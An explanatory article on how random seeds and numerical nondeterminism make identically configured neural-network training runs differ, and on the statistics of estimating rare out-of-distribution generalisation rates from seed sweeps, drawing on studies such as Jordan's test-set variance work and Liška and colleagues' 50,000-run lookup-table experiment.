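# How many random seeds are needed to detect rare generalisation in neural network training

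## What is a random seed, and what does it change in a trained network?

A random seed is a number that starts a computer's random number generator. Programs that train neural networks use this generator at many points, so training the same network on the same data with different seeds produces different models. These models usually score almost the same on an ordinary test, but they can behave quite differently on unfamiliar kinds of input. Sometimes only one training run in a hundred, or in several hundred, produces a model that handles unfamiliar input in a particular way. Researchers may want that rare model because it has found the general rule behind its examples, or fear it because it has learned the wrong goal. They can use statistics to work out how many runs they need to find such a model, or to be reasonably sure that it is very rare, but the answer depends on what varies between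 runs.

### The random choices in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or an arithmetic problem, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Training starts with weights that encode nothing about the task. The training program feeds the network a small batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs, called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with further batches for thousands or millions of steps.

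Training uses randomness in several places. The program draws the network's starting weights at random. It also shuffles the examples, which determines what each batch contains and the order in which the batches update the weights. Image recognition programs often alter each picture at random, for instance by flipping it left to right (data augmentation). Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step.

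All these draws come from a pseudorandom generator, whose numbers look random but are determined entirely by the seed. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, points out that there is no intuitive explanation for why one seed should turn out better than another. Seeds with nearby numbers, such as 42 and 43, produce draws no more alike than those from 42 and 9,000.

Small differences at the start of training can grow large. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice with identical random choices, but changed a single weight in the second run by the smallest amount the computer can store. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41% of test images correctly and the other 31%. Both finished at about 90%, but over many repetitions the one-weight change produced roughly as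 much variety among the finished networks as a new set of starting weights.

### Why the same seed can give a different network

Given that sensitivity, a seed determines the result only if the machine carries out every later calculation in exactly the same way, which it often does not. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used neural-network library PyTorch, warns that identical seeds may give different results across versions of the library, across platforms, and between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most training.

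The same seed can give different results on different hardware, mainly because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. Suppose a machine kept only three digits. Then 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in an order that depends on the chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a second cause. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each use their own random number generator, so they produce three different sequences from the same seed. The paper therefore distinguishes determinism (the same result every time on one machine) from reproducibility (the same result, to the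 last bit, on different hardware). The "deterministic mode" in most training software provides only determinism.

Differences caused by the order of rounding are called numerical nondeterminism, and they can determine whether a network generalises. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that changing the number of processor threads while keeping the seed fixed flipped roughly a sixth to a fifth of outcomes between success and failure, but did not detectably change how many runs succeeded overall.

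Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows training. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps on AMD and on NVIDIA chips and got results identical to the last bit. In their timing tests on AMD chips, the method lengthened each training step by 12 to 60% at the larger input sizes. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee identical results, and even moving from two GPUs to four changes them. Anyone who wants to study a particular rare network should therefore save its weights, since rerunning the seed may not reproduce it. Estimating how often such networks occur doesn't require reproducing any particular one.

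### Tests on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution test uses new examples of the same kind as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data. For example, in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers (the network design behind most language models) on 30 million sums of numbers with up to 40 digits. They used new sums of numbers with up to 40 digits for the in-distribution test and sums of numbers with up to 100 digits for the out-of-distribution test.

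In one experiment, ten networks saw the training data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All ten ended with a training loss close to zero and answered the in-distribution sums perfectly. Their scores on longer sums varied widely. The best network was nearly perfect even at 100 digits, while others fell far short. Testing only up to 40 digits would have made the ten networks look equivalent. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes the same pattern in another setting, where changing the starting weights and the data order did not affect in-distribution accuracy but in extreme cases moved out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

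Zero-shot generalisation is correct behaviour on a kind of input or task for which the model had no training examples. One example is a network that correctly answers 70-digit sums after training on sums of at most 40 digits. Some authors use the term only for whole tasks. *The Right Time Matters* (2024) defines it as effective performance on unseen tasks after training on others, and counts a task as a success when the model's score passes a threshold.

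Either way, one has to know what the training data contained, which can be hard to establish. The networks in *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) learned addition on inputs up to length 16 and related tasks on inputs up to length 32. An addition problem of length 20 was therefore new to them, but inputs of that length were not. Only lengths above 32 were entirely new. Even between lengths 17 and 32, not all of the five seeds succeeded. The problem is worse with large language models, because their training sets are so huge that nobody can be certain a given task was absent, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Small networks trained on invented data avoid this difficulty, and they need little enough compute that one can train them hundreds of times.

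### Runs, sweeps and success rates

A run is one complete training of one network, and it is the unit to count. A seed sweep is a set of runs that share everything except their random choices: the same network design, the same data, the same settings. To turn the scores of a sweep into a count, a researcher needs a success threshold, a score fixed in advance that a run must reach to count as having generalised. The success rate, written p, is the probability that a fresh run of a given training setup reaches it. If S is the score of a fresh run and τ the threshold, then

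p = Pr(S ≥ τ).

If k of n runs in a sweep reach the threshold, the estimated success rate is k/n. A run that shows the outcome of interest counts as a success even if that outcome is harmful.

A recent large sweep shows how much depends on τ. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained a small Transformer 278 times on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, varying only the starting weights and the data order. They then trained each network further on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each training example for this task, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups. A run here includes both stages of training.

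The losses at the end of the first stage were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. With a success threshold of 0.30, 15 of the 278 runs succeeded (5.4%). With a threshold of 0.40, only three did (about 1%), and with 0.205, the upper edge of Yang and Park's lowest group, 62 did (22%). So p is undefined until someone chooses a threshold, and a researcher who chooses it after seeing the scores can get almost any rate between 1% and 22%.

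The rate also applies to only one setup. A different learning rate (the size of the steps in which training shifts the weights) or a larger training set makes a new setup with its own p. Similarly, Bethard argues that when comparing network designs, runs that vary only the seed give a small and biased sample of what a design can produce, because the other settings could have varied too.

### One training is one draw

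A training setup can be thought of as a distribution over possible models, from which each run draws one. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) treats the training algorithm as a source of random samples from a space of functions. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the artifact, a particular trained model, from the procedure that made it. They released 25 separately trained copies of the language model BERT because most published findings about BERT rested on very few copies and might have applied only to those artifacts. The success rate is a property of the procedure, since any one trained network either reaches the threshold or misses it.

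Such distributions vary in shape. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained an image classifier with 10,000 seeds and tested it in-distribution. The scores formed a single narrow cluster around 90.0%, ranging from 89.0% to 90.8%, so the average describes nearly every run fairly well. In the city experiment, a reader could learn nothing about the three runs that reached 0.40 from an average over all 278.

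Language models and image generators also use randomness when they produce output, which is easy to confuse with the randomness of training. A trained language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. *LLMbench* (2026) explains that at any "temperature" setting above zero, the program draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt produces different answers. At temperature zero the program should always take the most probable word, but some variation can remain. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of exact repeats to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini at this setting produced distinct outputs. All of these answers come from one set of weights, so although a thousand of them may describe that network very precisely, they count as only one run when estimating p.

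Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured both layers of variation together. They trained 25 image generators that differed only in their seeds, generated ten sets of images from each, and scored every set with FID, a standard measure of image quality. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.44 between networks and 0.14 between image sets from the same network, so retraining changed the score about three times as much as drawing new images. Drawing ten times as many images from one network would reduce the 0.14 but not the 0.44.

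Researchers can turn off random sampling when a language model generates answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, using a different seed each time, and always took the most probable word at test time. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They attribute this spread to training and suggest that roughly one run in three comes out low, but one low score in three would also be unsurprising if the true rate were one in ten or one in two.

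### Can, usually, cannot

People make very different claims about p when they describe the results of a sweep. The weakest claim is that a setup can generalise, which means only that p is above zero. One successful run is enough to establish this, whatever happened in the others. Zhou and colleagues, for example, report accuracy above 98% on 100-digit sums from the best of ten trials, which is legitimate for this purpose. The only room for doubt is in the test. Some of its examples may have leaked into the training data, or the threshold may have been so low that a network could pass by guessing. Testing the saved network on new questions will catch a lucky score, and searching the training data may reveal a leak.

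The claim that a setup usually generalises is about the size of p, and the best of ten runs tells us almost nothing about that. The evidence has to include every run, even the failures. Zhou and colleagues show all their trials and, on that basis, call the ability fragile in the same paper that announces the record.

If a setup cannot generalise, p is exactly zero, but no number of failed runs can prove this. More failures only lower the highest plausible value of p. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, in principle, a network could start with weights that already produce the correct output for every input. This is extremely improbable and can be ignored in practice, but it rules out a general proof that a setup cannot generalise.

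In practice, the worry is that a rare outcome will be mistaken for an impossible one. Yang and Park also trained networks on data in which no statement linked a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. None of the 30 runs of further training reached 0.205 on the mixed test, and they write that the first stage of training had made a shared map of the two groups "impossible". But a setup that succeeds in 1% of runs would fail 30 times in a row about 74% of the time, even if all 30 runs were fully independent trainings. The network itself could do better, since its score rose well above chance when Yang and Park trained it to copy the internal representations of a network that had seen mixed data.

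When one setup fails, people also tend to conclude that similar setups cannot succeed. Earlier attempts to make Transformers add longer numbers than they had trained on had reached at most one and a half times the training length, and researchers asked whether the design had some built-in limit. Zhou and colleagues changed how the network receives the position of each digit, wrote the numbers with the units first, and marked matching digits with matching labels. Their best run reached two and a half times the training length, and they concluded that there was "no inherent limitation". The earlier failures were evidence only about the setups that people had tried. To prove that a network cannot learn the rule, researchers would need an argument about the network itself, for example that it is too small to represent the rule.

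## Do identical runs really differ, or do their test scores only fluctuate?

Success rates are calculated from test scores, and each score comes from a limited set of questions. A network that would answer 90% of all possible questions correctly might score 91% on one set and 89% on another. Scores in a sweep can therefore differ because some networks are better than others, or only because some were luckier with the questions. On ordinary in-distribution tests, most of the spread between fully trained networks is due to luck. But on out-of-distribution tests, networks from the same training setup can differ enormously, and a longer test would not remove the differences.

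### Lucky seeds on an ordinary test

Picard trained image classifiers with 10,000 seeds and concluded that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others". The best seed's accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher than the worst's, a gap that computer vision researchers commonly treat as significant. In a smaller set of longer runs, the spread between seeds did not shrink after accuracy stopped rising.

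Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested whether seeds that score well on one set of test images also score well on another. Jordan used CIFAR-10, the same collection of small photographs that Picard had used, which includes 10,000 test images. He trained one network design for 4, 16 or 64 passes through the training data, with 60,000 runs at each length. After 64 passes, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. A few runs scored above 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than the average run.

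Jordan then divided the test images into two halves of 5,000 and scored every network on both. If high scores came from better networks, the networks that scored well on one half should also have scored well on the other. They did after 4 passes, but after 64 passes the link had almost vanished. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Someone who retrained this classifier many times and kept the highest scorer would have gained almost nothing on new photographs.

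Picard scored each network on a single test set, so a better network could not be told apart from one that scored well by chance on those examples. Some of the spread in Picard's scores may still have been real, because most of the runs lasted only 30 seconds and Jordan found real differences between briefly trained networks.

### How much of the spread is real?

To explain the result, Jordan looked at errors on individual images. Some images are misclassified by every run, most by none, and the rest by only some runs. We write εᵢ for the share of runs that misclassify image i. Errors are independent if misclassifying one image makes a run neither more nor less likely to misclassify another.

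A run's success on one test image turned out to be nearly independent of its success on another. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the almost 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

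With independent errors, a test score behaves like the average of n coin flips, each with its own bias. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is then

noise variance = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For the networks trained for 64 passes, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. Equally good networks would therefore produce nearly all of the spread by missing different images.

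A simpler formula treats every image as equally hard. For an average accuracy a, it gives a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 0.23 points here. That is too high, because images that every network gets right, or every network gets wrong, add nothing to the spread. But the formula is still useful as an upper limit. If the scores in a sweep vary by much more than this limit, independent errors cannot be the whole explanation.

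What remains after subtracting the noise is an estimate of the real differences:

real variance = n/(n − 1) × [variance of test scores − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)].

Jordan calls this the distribution-wise variance, meaning the variance the scores would have if every network were tested on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. The table compares it with the raw spread in five of Jordan's setups. ImageNet is a much larger photograph collection, and the BERT rows come from fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a new task. The last column is the distribution-wise variance as a share of the total, which is also roughly the fraction of a run's lead over the average that one should expect to remain on a new test.

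| Training setup | Standard deviation of test scores (points) | Estimated real standard deviation (points) | Real share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ImageNet, 100 passes | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

BERT-Large is the exception among the fully trained networks. Jordan fine-tuned it and the smaller BERT-Base 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For BERT-Base, the top 15% of seeds on one set of questions beat the average by just 0.09 points on another. BERT-Large was unstable. Its accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between runs, and a seed that did well on one set of questions tended to do well on the other. Some researchers had recommended fine-tuning BERT several times and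 keeping the best result, which was good advice for BERT-Large but mostly selected BERT-Base networks that happened to suit the questions. Language models trained from scratch seem to follow a similar pattern. In the fifty runs of *PolyPythias* (2025), accuracy at each model size was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs where the loss had suddenly jumped during training.

The raw spread of test scores can hide such instability. When Jordan raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0, the standard deviation of the scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated real variance rose fivefold.

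Both formulas need each image's error rate, which takes many runs to measure. For two-class tasks, Jordan derived a shortcut that needs only the average error rate. It relies on the share of runs that choose a label roughly matching how often that label is correct. For example, if 30% of runs label each image in a group "cat", about 30% of those images are cats. The variance of the test scores is then about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images, as long as the real differences between runs are small. With 5% errors on 10,000 images, the standard deviation would be 0.16 percentage points. The shortcut predicted the spread closely on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. One run is enough to estimate the error rate, so a researcher can work out in advance how large a gap chance could produce between two seeds.

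The upper limit on noise also applies to recent language models. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek-reasoning runs scored at least 7.5 points below the other two on the same 1,000 questions. If the runs' errors were independent, the noise in each score would have a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points, and a gap that large would be very unlikely from noise alone. So the low run was probably a worse model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that variation from training is roughly twice the sampling error of a test that size. Three runs are enough to show that Jordan's reassuring result does not hold for every training setup.

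### Real differences on unfamiliar inputs

The classic evidence from out-of-distribution tests predates Jordan's analysis and comes from language networks that are now obsolete. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) gave small networks a simple rewriting task. Each network received a string of symbols from an alphabet of 40 and had to replace each symbol with three others from a set that belonged to that symbol alone. All 100,000 training strings had between 5 and 10 symbols, and no symbol appeared twice in a string. A network that had learned only which outputs belong to which input symbol should also handle repeated symbols and other string lengths.

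Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their seeds, and tested each on four sets of 2,000 strings:

| Test strings | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 99.85% | 0.03 | 99.73% | 99.88% |
| With repeated symbols | 86.67% | 13.39 | 45.70% | 99.85% |
| Short (1–4 symbols) | 64.36% | 18.61 | 32.80% | 96.35% |
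| Long (11–15 symbols) | 32.09% | 20.63 | 0.15% | 97.60% |

If errors on the 2,000 test strings were independent, the scores would have a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points. The spreads on the three unfamiliar sets are at least twelve times that, so chance errors on the test strings can explain almost none of the variation.

The networks that handled repeated symbols well tended to fail on long strings, with a correlation of −0.71 between the two scores. One network scored 99.85% on repeated symbols and 1.40% on long strings, while another scored 45.70% and 97.60%. If the scores had differed only by chance, the correlation between two separate sets of strings would have been near zero, so the networks had learned different things. No network did well on every set, and the best average over the three unfamiliar sets was 79.52%. Each kind of generalisation had its own success rate, and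 the best network for repeated symbols would probably have been a bad choice for long strings.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found the same pattern with real English sentences. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

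They then tried sentence pairs that expose a shortcut, which is to answer "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are identical. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Even if the test had contained only 100 such pairs, independent errors would have produced a standard deviation of less than 4 points.

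How much the runs differed depended on the grammar of the sentences. When the first sentence contained an extra phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. On passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", no model got more than 4% right. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so even the best models were only modestly better than chance on swapped sentences. The 100 runs differed in how strongly they relied on the shortcut, but none had mastered the grammar. If success had required 90% accuracy on swapped sentences, none of the 100 runs would have succeeded, so runs can really differ without any of them generalising well.

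In other tasks the outcomes fall into two clusters. In the bracket-matching task of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a network scores 100% out of distribution if it has learned one rule and 0% if it has learned another.

### Why both findings hold

We can reconcile the two bodies of evidence by looking at whether errors occur together. Jordan proves that the real variance between runs equals the average covariance between errors on two randomly chosen test items. The covariance is zero if runs that miss one item are no more or less likely to miss the other, and positive if the same runs tend to miss both.

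Suppose that half of all runs learn a rule that answers every test item correctly, and the other half learn a rule that gets every item wrong. Each item then has a 50% error rate across runs. If these errors were independent, scores on a 10,000-item test would cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. But every run scores either 0% or 100%, so the standard deviation is 50 percentage points however long the test is. Adding items reduces the chance variation in each score but not the difference between the two groups.

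On familiar images, each network gets a different scattering of hard cases wrong, but the total number of errors is almost the same. On average, two of McCoy and colleagues' models gave different labels to about 7% of the ordinary test examples. On unfamiliar inputs, however, one learned rule can determine thousands of answers at once.

Training pushes all runs towards a similar error rate on familiar inputs, because it corrects any rule that often fails on the training data. But when two rules agree on nearly all the training examples and differ only on other inputs, training does not push runs towards either one. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that there are many such solutions and that training favours none of them, so the starting weights and the order of the data determine which one a run reaches.

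In Jordan's data, the same 1,000 ImageNet classifiers show both fluctuating test scores and real differences between runs. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the standard test images and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a newer set intended to match the original. On three sets with systematically different pictures, it was between 0.179 and 0.257, with the highest figure on a set of sketches. With a standard deviation of 0.257, a typical group of 50 runs would contain two that really differ by over a point.

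A network's advantage on one of these sets rarely carried over to another. The only notable correlation was between two sets that both contain many sketches, where one score explained 14% of the variance in the other. Jordan wrote that the reason for the extra variance was unknown, but pointed to a theoretical result that, in much simpler models, behaviour on kinds of input missing from the training data depends more on the starting weights.

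The ImageNet differences are far smaller than those in the two language experiments. A change in the kind of input makes real differences possible, but their size depends on the task. The only way to learn how large they are is to run the sweep and compare its spread with the noise.

### The best of many scores is too high

Noise matters most to someone who is searching for a rare result, because the highest score in a large sweep is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose that n networks are equally good and that each score contains independent, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. Then

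expected best score ≈ average score + σ√(2 ln n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 10, 100 and 1,000 runs the formula puts the best score 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7 standard deviations above the average. It overshoots somewhat, since the exact values are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2. The excess grows slowly but never stops growing.

Luck also lowers the worst score by the same amount. For Jordan's 60,000 fully trained networks, the formula gives a gap between best and worst of 2 × 0.149 × √(2 ln 60,000), or 1.4 points, which is the gap Jordan observed. A more exact calculation gives about 1.3. With a success threshold of 95%, about three of the 60,000 networks would have passed by chance alone, and they would have looked like a rare kind of network that appears once in 20,000 runs. On new images, all three would probably have scored close to 94.4%.

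Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated choosing the best score among equally good candidates, each tested on 500 questions. The best score overstated the true accuracy by 1.5 points with 3 candidates, 3.1 with 10 and 4.0 with 50. When one team could choose from 50 candidates and its rival from 3, the first team appeared to win 94% of the time. The simulation was about trying many prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for trying many seeds, so a comparison between two training methods can come out wrong simply because one had more runs.

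The effect is visible in public rankings of AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports entering the same model twice in Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by user votes. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, in *SOTA or Luck?*. Two of the 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%, which they estimated was 0.9 points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also chose a winner using half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half, much as Jordan had split the CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the winner's first score was 2.4 points too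 high.

### Retesting the winner

Researchers can correct for this by keeping the winning network's weights fixed and scoring it on items that played no part in choosing it. Reusing the old items would not help, because a network that always gives its most probable answer would just get the same score again. Training again with new seeds would instead measure how often the setup produces such a network.

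*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) shows how much a score can change when the same system is measured again. The researchers repeatedly modified the software around a language model and kept a change when the score improved. Three of the winning versions first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. In another series, one score was high by luck, and none of the next eight candidates beat it, although their scores were within the noise. The researchers now remeasure each winner before comparing anything with it.

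The fresh test needs enough items to confirm the claimed difference. The standard error of a score (the typical size of its noise) is at most 50/√m percentage points for m independent items, which is 5 points for 100 items and 1 point for 2,500. A hundred items would easily confirm that a network handles long strings at 97% when most of the other runs score near 30%, but confirming a small advantage takes far more. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that on 64 fresh items the error was as large as a typical gain, and estimates that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. It recommends publishing the fresh score and its standard error next to the score used for selection.

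In a sweep meant to estimate a success rate, the runs just below the threshold also need a retest. Retesting only the runs that passed can lower the count of successes but never raise it, so the estimated rate will be too low.

Le and Cao found in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) that how much of one run's lead over another remains on a retest depends on what the test measures. They studied certified robustness. An image counts as certified for a network if a program can prove that no change to its pixels, up to a fixed size, would alter the network's answer. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. They stopped each run at a set accuracy, so the networks within each group were almost equally accurate.

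Their certified robustness varied widely. At one size of pixel change, the MNIST networks had certificates for 54% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for their accuracy. Le and Cao then split their 100 test images per dataset into two halves, following Jordan. On MNIST, seeds that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of at least 96.6% at every size of change. On the Mars pictures, the correlation ranged from 83.4% down to 31.1%.

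Le and Cao's conclusion that a seed's advantage may not carry over to a second test is sound practical advice, but the low Mars correlations do not prove that the differences between those networks were only noise. With 50 images in each half, chance can introduce noise of up to about 7 points into a score on either dataset. That is small compared with the 28.9-point spread on MNIST. But where the Mars correlation was lowest, the networks' scores on all 100 images had a standard deviation of only 5.9 points, so noise could have hidden a real advantage. Ten networks are also very few for measuring a correlation. The 95% confidence interval around the 31.1% runs from roughly −40% to 79%, which is consistent with either no carry-over or a great deal. A few hundred more Mars images would reduce the noise in each network's score, but only more runs would narrow that interval much.

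## How did a rare success hide in the average of 50,000 networks?

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained one small network design 50,000 times on a task that involved combining lookup tables. The networks averaged 19.60% on questions withheld from training. About 375 of them (0.75%) scored above 90%, too few to change the average much. The task is simple enough to define success exactly, and 50,000 runs are enough to measure a success rate below 1%.

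### The lookup-table task

There are eight binary strings of length three, from 000 to 111. A lookup table pairs each of them with one of the same eight strings, using every string once as an output. No rule connects inputs to outputs, so a network can only memorise the table. Since the outputs have the same form as the inputs, one can also feed the output of one table into another. This is a composition. In the paper's example, the network must apply table g and then table c, and write down both results:

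| Input | After g | After c | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 010 | 101 | 010101 |
| 001 | 110 | 111 | 110111 |
| 010 | 001 | 000 | 001000 |

Liška and colleagues randomly generated eight tables, which they call atomic tasks, and formed all 64 ordered pairs of them. For each pair, they trained the networks on six of the eight inputs and withheld the other two, which gave 128 test items in total.

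Suppose that 010 is one of the withheld inputs for "g, then c". Table g turns 010 into 001, and table c turns 001 into 000. A network that has learned both tables and can chain them will answer 001000, although that question was not in its training data. A network that has only memorised the six training answers could at best use elimination. The final strings of a composition are all different, so two candidates remain, and guessing between them would be right about half the time. A score well above 50% therefore suggests that the network is combining the tables.

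The networks were recurrent, so they read each prompt one character at a time and carried a memory forward. Each network trained first on a million examples of single tables, then on another million that mixed single tables with pairs. By the end, most networks had mastered the questions they had trained on.

Before the big sweep, Liška and colleagues checked that a recurrent network of this kind could represent the solution. They designed a step-by-step procedure for chaining tables, trained the internal memory of a smaller version directly to follow it, and then taught that network the eight single tables. It answered 96% of all single-table and paired questions correctly, so suitable weights existed. They then used the sweep to measure how often ordinary training would find weights as good without this help.

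### The results of the sweep

About 2% of the 50,000 networks scored above 80% on the withheld items, and 0.75% scored above 90%. At least one was perfect.

Luck on the test items cannot explain a score of 90%. If a typical network's errors were independent, the noise in its score on 128 items would have a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points, which would put 90% about 20 standard deviations above the average.

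Liška and colleagues also ran three baselines. Random characters scored 0.00%. Six random bits would match the right answer once in 64 attempts, or 1.6% of the time (the paper lists 0.01, probably a fraction rather than a percentage). The most demanding baseline was a set of 1,000 networks trained on prompts whose table names had no consistent relation to the tables. These networks could still use accidental similarities between tables, and averaged 4.56%. All three baselines were far below 80%. Untrained networks with random weights did no better than chance, so the successes came from training, not from starting weights that happened to solve the task already.

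With about 375 successes in 50,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 0.67% to 0.83%. This interval applies only to one set of eight tables. Another random set might have a different rate, since some tables happen to resemble each other more than others do.

### What the successful networks had learned

The successes were partial. A person who understands the prompts would read "gc" as an instruction to apply g and then c. To test whether the networks did this, Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 more with shuffled names for the pairs. Each name still referred to a single pair of tables, but its letters no longer identified them. The distribution of scores hardly changed, so the letters in the original names had not helped. The networks treated each name as an arbitrary label, and the successful ones presumably worked out from the six training answers which tables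 it stood for.

This strategy works only for pairs that appear in training. In a further experiment, whose data the paper does not show, networks trained on some of the pairs did poorly on the others. The 0.75% is therefore a success rate for new inputs to familiar pairs. The same 50,000 networks could well have had a success rate of zero on new pairs.

Another follow-up trained 7,000 networks on pairs alone, without the single-table examples. Of these, 5.55% scored above 90%, more than seven times the original rate. Learning the tables separately was evidently not what made networks succeed, and Liška and colleagues suggest that the successful ones built their own representation of each table from the pairs. However, more networks than before also fell to the baseline level. A comparison of averages could easily have missed the improvement, because the two changes pull the mean in opposite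 directions.

In their last follow-up, Liška and colleagues tested whether good starting weights explained the successes. They trained 1,000 more times from the starting weights of a run that had generalised perfectly, and did the same with those of one of the worst runs. The two sets of results had similar distributions, and most of the reruns from the "good" weights failed. They concluded that starting weights had no effect on the odds of generalising, and that chance events during training, such as the order of the examples and of the weight updates, decided the outcome.

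The reruns show that these starting weights did not determine the result, but a smaller influence is still possible. At a rate of 0.75%, chance alone would produce about 3 to 13 successes in 1,000 reruns, so starting weights that doubled the odds could have gone unnoticed. The comparison also covered only two sets of starting weights, both drawn from the same narrow range.

### Later work on the same task

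Within months, other researchers had found a way to make success on this test routine. Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, used recurrent networks with attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to each part of the input as the network produces each part of its answer. When applying the second table, for example, the network should attend to that table's name. They added a penalty to the training loss for looking in the wrong place:

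extra loss = −(1/T) × Σ log aₜ,

where T is the number of steps in the answer and aₜ is the weight that the network puts on the correct input symbol at step t. The penalty is zero when all the weight is on the correct symbols, and grows as the weight moves elsewhere.

All eight guided runs came close to 100% on withheld inputs. They also did well on pairs missing from training, unlike the successful networks in the original study. Without guidance, no network size that Hupkes and colleagues tried averaged more than 30% over the withheld data. But guidance requires the correct attention pattern for every training example, which nobody knows for most real tasks.

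*On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (Baan, Leible and colleagues, 2019) lists the result of every run. On withheld inputs, the five ordinary networks scored between 20% and 23%, and the five guided ones all scored 100%. On pairs of tables that the networks had seen only individually, the ordinary networks scored 0 to 6% and the guided ones 69 to 97%. Both groups had the same design, so the design did not prevent high scores.

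*Transcoding compositionally* (Korrel, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) then removed the need for labels. It added a module between the parts of the network that read the prompt and write the answer, and forced that module to pick out one input symbol at a time. All ten runs scored 100% on withheld inputs, withheld pairs and tables seen only on their own. The ordinary networks in the same study averaged 38% on the withheld inputs.

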